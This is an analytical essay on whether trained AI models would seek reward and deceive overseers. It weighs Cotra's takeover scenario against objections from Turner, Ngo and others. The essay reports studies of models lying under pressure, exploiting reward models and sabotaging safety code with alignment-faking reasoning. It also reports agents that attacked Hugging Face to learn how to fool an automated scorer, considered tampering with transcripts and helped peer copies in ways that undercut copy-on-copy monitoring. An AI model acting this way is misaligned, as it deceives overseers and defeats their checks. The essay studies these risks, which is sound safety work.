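Cotra rejects two other reassuring comparisons with humans, and neither reply relies on evolution. One comparison is with children who learn not to steal. She rejects it partly because Alex may already understand reward when the lessons begin. She adds that instead of an aversion to clever tricks, Alex might pick up some other preference that happened to go with high scores early on, such as a dislike of sameness.

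The other comparison starts from the fact that psychopaths are rare among humans. Cotra answers that people living under another group's control need not be psychopaths to rebel. Her answer is about Alex's position, so unlike her reply about lying, it works even if Alex's morality resembles ours.

A critic could fairly object that Cotra uses human comparisons selectively. She uses baristas, office politicians and spies to show how Alex would respond to incentives, but when humans behave well, she warns that Alex is different. She would reply that the spies only illustrate a conclusion she had already reached by asking which behaviour scores best. The optimists in these exchanges rely more on human comparisons than she does. Their argument would be stronger if they could show that trained models resist lying.

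### Models under pressure to lie

A model can say something false because it is mistaken, so a test of lying first has to establish what the model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,500 test cases for such a test in *The MASK Benchmark*. In each case, they asked a model neutral questions about a fact several times and counted its answer as a belief only if it stayed consistent. They also gave the model a prompt that pressured it to say something false about the same fact, for example in a press statement. They counted the statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's belief, but did not count evasive answers as lies.

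They tested 30 models, and none of those in their main results was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. These models are now several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. A more informative result is that bigger models knew more but tended to lie more when pressed. Across 27 models, training computation had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

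The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, in a way meant to remove the pressure. Its answers matched the researchers' labels in 83.6% of cases, which suggests that most of the falsehoods were not simple mistakes.

These results are evidence against the idea that lying is too difficult or unnatural for a language model to do often. They are weaker evidence for Cotra's claim about reward. The pressure to lie came from the prompt, and a model that writes a false press statement may be doing as it was told. Ren and colleagues did not measure whether lying had earned these models more reward in training. They think the differences between models probably reflect design decisions and later training, which suggests that developers have some control over how much their models lie. But simple fixes helped only a little. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty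 score of one small model, Llama-2-7B, by 12.2%.

The optimists can find better support in *Think Before You Lie*, in which Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google DeepMind, had models choose between an honest option and a deceptive one in dilemmas where being honest meant losing something. In one, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise, which varied from $1,000 to $100,000. The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered at once, and tended to become more honest when they reasoned first. Humans tend to become less honest when they have time to think. Cotra seems to be right that human habits are a poor guide to AI, but in this case the difference is reassuring.

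The honest answers were also more stable. Yuan and colleagues reworded the dilemmas, ran the models again and added random noise to their internal activity. Each of these turned deceptive answers into honest ones more often than the reverse. They suggest that deception occupies smaller, less stable regions of a model's internal space, so a model that keeps reasoning tends to drift out of them. This is close to what the optimists mean when they call honesty natural, and it involves no comparison with human evolution.

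Yuan and colleagues' results do not yet show that Alex would be honest. The models were recommending what a person should do, and that person would face the imagined consequences. A model could give excellent advice about honesty and still flatter its evaluators. The models also tended to become less honest as the consequences of honesty worsened, as Cotra's argument would lead us to expect. All of them had already been trained to follow instructions, so their stable honesty may come from that training rather than from anything gradient descent favours by itself, a question Yuan and colleagues leave open. If the training is responsible, that would support the concession in Cotra's footnote that feedback meant to encourage honesty might make lying hard for an AI.

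To find out whether that difficulty would persist in Alex, researchers would have to vary the reward for lying during training. They could train copies of a model with evaluators who hold a known false belief, give each copy a different bonus for agreeing with that belief, and measure how large the bonus must be before the model stops telling the truth.

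## Whether a trained model would seek reward

Cotra's takeover scenario starts with a model, Alex, that wants reward. She explains which behaviour human feedback would score highest, but a model could behave that way without caring about the score. In the comments under *Without specific countermeasures*, Turner asked why training should make reward a goal. Cotra's argument depends much more on the answer than on anything about evolution.

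Reward arrives after the model has acted. Suppose a person smiles at one of Alex's answers and Magma records a high score. Gradient descent then strengthens whatever happened inside Alex to produce that answer. In one of the simplest methods, the change to the network's numbers $\theta$ is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ is the reward and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The gradient gives the direction that makes the action more likely, and $R$ sets how far the numbers move that way. Alex need not perceive $R$ at all. The update might strengthen an urge to make people smile, an urge to finish the job, or a habit with no goal behind it. Turner wanted to know why it would strengthen a desire for $R$.

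He pointed out that neuroscientists know electrical stimulation of certain brain areas is highly rewarding, yet they don't put electrodes in their own heads, even though the brain very likely does some kind of reinforcement learning.

### Reward in the brain

Turner compares AI training with within-lifetime learning, which is what a brain learns from experience during one life. Pope's objection that natural selection never supervises what a brain learns does not apply to this comparison, because the brain's reward system does supervise that learning. Dopamine signals behave much like prediction errors, the differences between expected and received reward that some reinforcement learning algorithms use. When experimenters trigger these signals artificially, animals change their behaviour roughly as those algorithms predict.

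One proposal compares natural selection to the whole field of machine learning research, and lifetime learning to the training loop, including its reward function. On this mapping, humans aim neither at genetic fitness nor at maximising the reward signals in their own brains. An AI could likewise pursue something that is neither what its developers intended nor what scored best in training.

A critic replied that developers specify their goals far more densely than evolution did. The proposer compared about five months of AI training with the roughly fifty years it takes to count someone's grandchildren, a factor of 120. The critic thought selection needs thousands of years to produce a noticeable trait, and put the factor at 10,000 to 100,000 or more. They disagreed about how far an AI would stray from its developers' intentions. Turner's question involves only the other half of the mapping,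 between people and Alex. If people don't usually want their own reward signals, perhaps Alex wouldn't want its reward.

Christiano thinks the human case is very weak evidence. Reinforcement learning is only part of how a brain works, and evolution could favour brains that care about the outside world. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that reinforcement learning usually produces reward seekers, $O$ the hypothesis that it usually produces something else, and $W$ the fact that humans care about the outside world. Observing $W$ multiplies the odds of $O$ by

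$$\frac{P(W \mid O)}{P(W \mid S)}.$$

If evolution would probably have produced such humans anyway, so that $P(W \mid S)$ is 0.8, the factor is at most 1.25, which raises a 50% probability to at most about 56%. A defender of the comparison put $P(W \mid S)$ at about 0.2, in which case the factor could be as high as 5 and raise a 50% probability to about 83%.

The defender argued that a prehistoric parent who wanted only the pleasant feeling of having children would mostly have looked after them just as well, so natural selection would have done little to remove such parents. But such a parent probably wouldn't die for a child, which the defender accepted as a modest point for the other side. The strength of the neuroscientist example therefore depends partly on a guess about natural selection. Evolution matters to this part of the dispute as part of an objection to Cotra.

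### Cotra's answer about behaviour

Cotra replied that she was agnostic about whether Alex would value reward for its own sake. Her claim was about behaviour. She expected training to favour the strategy of working out how to get the most reward over always doing the nice thing. Many psychologies could produce the first strategy, so she described playing the training game as a filter on models. A model like Alex can work out which actions would score best, just as it can write a sonnet.

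Turner asked where the selection would come from, since designers would hardly throw away an impressive AI for missing reward on a single step. Cotra answered that she meant selection by gradient descent, not by designers. Turner still argued that Alex wouldn't seek reward unless it already wanted reward.

A small example shows how far her answer meets him. Suppose Alex can flatter an evaluator for a reward of 1 or answer honestly for a reward of 0, and flatters with probability $p$. If one adjustable number controls $p$ through the standard S-shaped (logistic) curve, the average push towards flattery is

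$$p(1-p)(1-0).$$

When $p$ is 0.5, the push is 0.25. When $p$ is 0.001, it is only about 0.001, and when $p$ is zero, there is no push. So gradient descent can strengthen only what the model sometimes does. But the process can start without Alex wanting reward, as long as Alex occasionally flatters someone, for whatever reason.

Neuroscientists keep $p$ at zero by never trying the electrode, and they have a good reason, since a craving for stimulation could displace everything else they care about. But if Alex has long-term goals, it has a reason to seek high scores, because they protect those goals from being changed by retraining. A neuroscientist would likewise try to get good performance ratings if their employer rewired the brain of anyone with poor ones.

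Turner's objection is stronger against a model with short-term goals, or with habits and no clear goals. Such a model might understand how to get more reward without trying to get it. Trained systems often miss the highest reward even on the tasks they were trained on. For example, AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, does not play perfect chess. Cotra's answer is therefore persuasive if Alex is far-sighted, but it doesn't establish that training would make Alex far-sighted.

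### Ngo's criticism

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks Cotra's claim about what happens "without specific countermeasures" is too strong. He expects reward to be a hard goal to learn, because a model receives text and video while it works but does not usually receive its reward as an input. He compares this to people finding it easier to care about their children than about their genes. He thinks training might eventually produce reward seekers, but guesses that before it did, superhuman AI would have arrived and either killed us or solved the alignment problem for us.

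Ngo still worries about AI seizing power. He finds it plausible that a model would first acquire some other long-term goal and pursue reward as a means to it, or that it would want reward only within the current episode. He doubts that it would want reward for its own sake over the long term. Even a model that wanted reward might not want lasting control. If its goal were the highest possible share of the available reward, it might rewrite its training to last one step, get a perfect score and stop.

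Christiano found this more convincing as an objection to certainty than to a 50% chance. He described a chain of events in which Alex does a task, people believe it did the task, they give it a high reward, and gradient descent strengthens the behaviour. A model that cares only about doing the task loses reward whenever people misjudge its work, but a model that cares about what people believe can avoid those losses. He also noted that models will understand reward during training, whereas our ancestors knew nothing about genes.

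Cotra put the chance that a model would care about some version of reward at roughly 50%. This is the $q$ in the earlier takeover calculation, and lowering it reduces the estimated takeover risk much only if sincere helpfulness becomes more likely instead. Ngo did say that a model might simply learn human values.

Another objection is that basic countermeasures might be enough. Magma could label examples of dangerous actions and train a second copy of Alex to watch for them. If Alex's copies pursue whatever scored well in training, the second copy scores well by reporting dangerous actions. The first copy might try to fool the second, and the method depends on people recognising the dangerous actions as bad, but it would not require a new theory of alignment.

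### Clumsy deception

Cotra had said she might change her mind if someone showed that good behaviour was especially natural for gradient descent. Ivan Vendrov offered such an argument in the comments under *Without specific countermeasures*. Gradient descent changes a model in small steps, and he assumed that abilities grow gradually too. On his argument, a skilled deceiver must therefore come after a clumsy one, which perhaps fools only careless supervisors. If Magma uses staged temptations and occasional expert supervisors to punish the clumsy deceiver, that model scores worse than a random one, and gradient descent changes course before it produces a skilled deceiver.

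In the flattery example, the reward for a clumsy attempt might be $-1$ instead of 1. The push becomes $-p(1-p)$, so $p$ falls while Alex is still bad at deception. Alex might almost never try to deceive people by the time it could do so successfully.

Adam Jermyn, another commenter, replied that a continuous change can still be very steep, especially in models with memory, which do much of their learning outside gradient descent. Vendrov said he would be surprised if a single training step produced a large jump in ability, though he wouldn't stake humanity's future on it. He also acknowledged that his plan needed safety work specifically on manipulation, which he said almost nobody was doing.

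A commenter called dsj raised a harder problem by distinguishing what Alex can do from what it does. Alex could consider deception early on, judge that it would probably get caught, and behave honestly while getting better at understanding and persuading people through harmless work, such as correcting their scientific misunderstandings. It would start deceiving them only once it expected to succeed, so Magma would never see the clumsy attempts that Vendrov wants to punish.

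This reply assumes that Alex is already trying to get reward, which is what Turner disputes. Vendrov's argument applies better to a model that starts deceiving without planning to. If Alex learns to plan for reward before it learns to deceive, the penalties may come too late.

### Training models to exploit reward

Experiments can now test some of this, though in several of them researchers first give the model the motive or method they are studying. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers described a model they had trained to exploit reward models, the programs that score an AI's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases in these programs, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit all but five of the biases. The model also exploited those five, although it had only read about them.

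A model can act on its beliefs about what a scorer likes, rather than just repeat behaviour that has earned reward before. This weakens the claim that reward is too abstract for a model to pursue. But it is only weak evidence of how often ordinary training would produce such a model, because the researchers gave the model the false beliefs and trained it to exploit them.

Another Anthropic study, from November 2025, used a setup closer to ordinary training. Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that they knew allowed those cheats. The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour in other situations worsened at about the same time. It tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of test runs. When researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending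 to be aligned.

The model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning on real tasks, but the researchers had chosen vulnerable tasks and taught it about the cheats. The resulting misbehaviour was also not clearly reward seeking, since sabotaging safety research is not an obvious way to get a higher score on a programming test. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Similar rewards for similar cheating therefore led to different behaviour elsewhere, depending on how the model understood the task. This fits Cotra's agnosticism about motives and supports Turner's warning against inferring a model's goals from its reward function.

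### Motives in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' motives in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They used about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that, as the investigators understood it, OpenAI had not built to demonstrate dangerous behaviour.

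Each agent had to break into a program using one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained improperly. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and much less to steal answers.

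OpenAI did not run the check the agents expected, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Like the model trained on invented biases, they acted on a belief about how someone would score them.

This looks more like reward seeking than a desire to do the assigned task, which many of the agents knew was impossible. It is also relevant to Ngo's doubt that reward means much to a model outside training, because these agents were chasing a score in an evaluation. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to trick the automated scorer rather than to mislead humans.

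Reward seeking doesn't explain everything, because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One set up a script to report on the scorer after its own run had ended. It reasoned that it would never see the result and that setting up the script would be altruistic. The agent that had first proposed such scripts deleted its own script minutes before submitting its work, because it judged the risk to its task greater than the likely benefit. Cotra (2026) says in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that agents often wanted to help their peers even when doing so had no particular benefit for their own tasks. That is a problem for any plan to have one copy of a model watch another.

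It is unclear where these motives came from. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain their helpfulness, but the investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues also relied on AI agents to read most of the material, and warned that those agents made mistakes and may have described the attackers too charitably.

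Cotra adds in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky or to pursue a long-term plan. They wanted a scorer to accept their work, whereas Alex in her 2022 story wants permanent control over its rewards. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers could exploit this difference. If an AI only wants a high score from a grader, developers can give it one without using the score to train the model.

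Scores that aren't used in training don't have to be higher for better work, so developers could always set them to the maximum. In Cotra's takeover story, if Alex already gets 100 for cooperating, it gains nothing from a takeover that also yields 100. Maximum scores would not satisfy an AI that wanted power over future models, or one that pursued high scores only as a means to something else.
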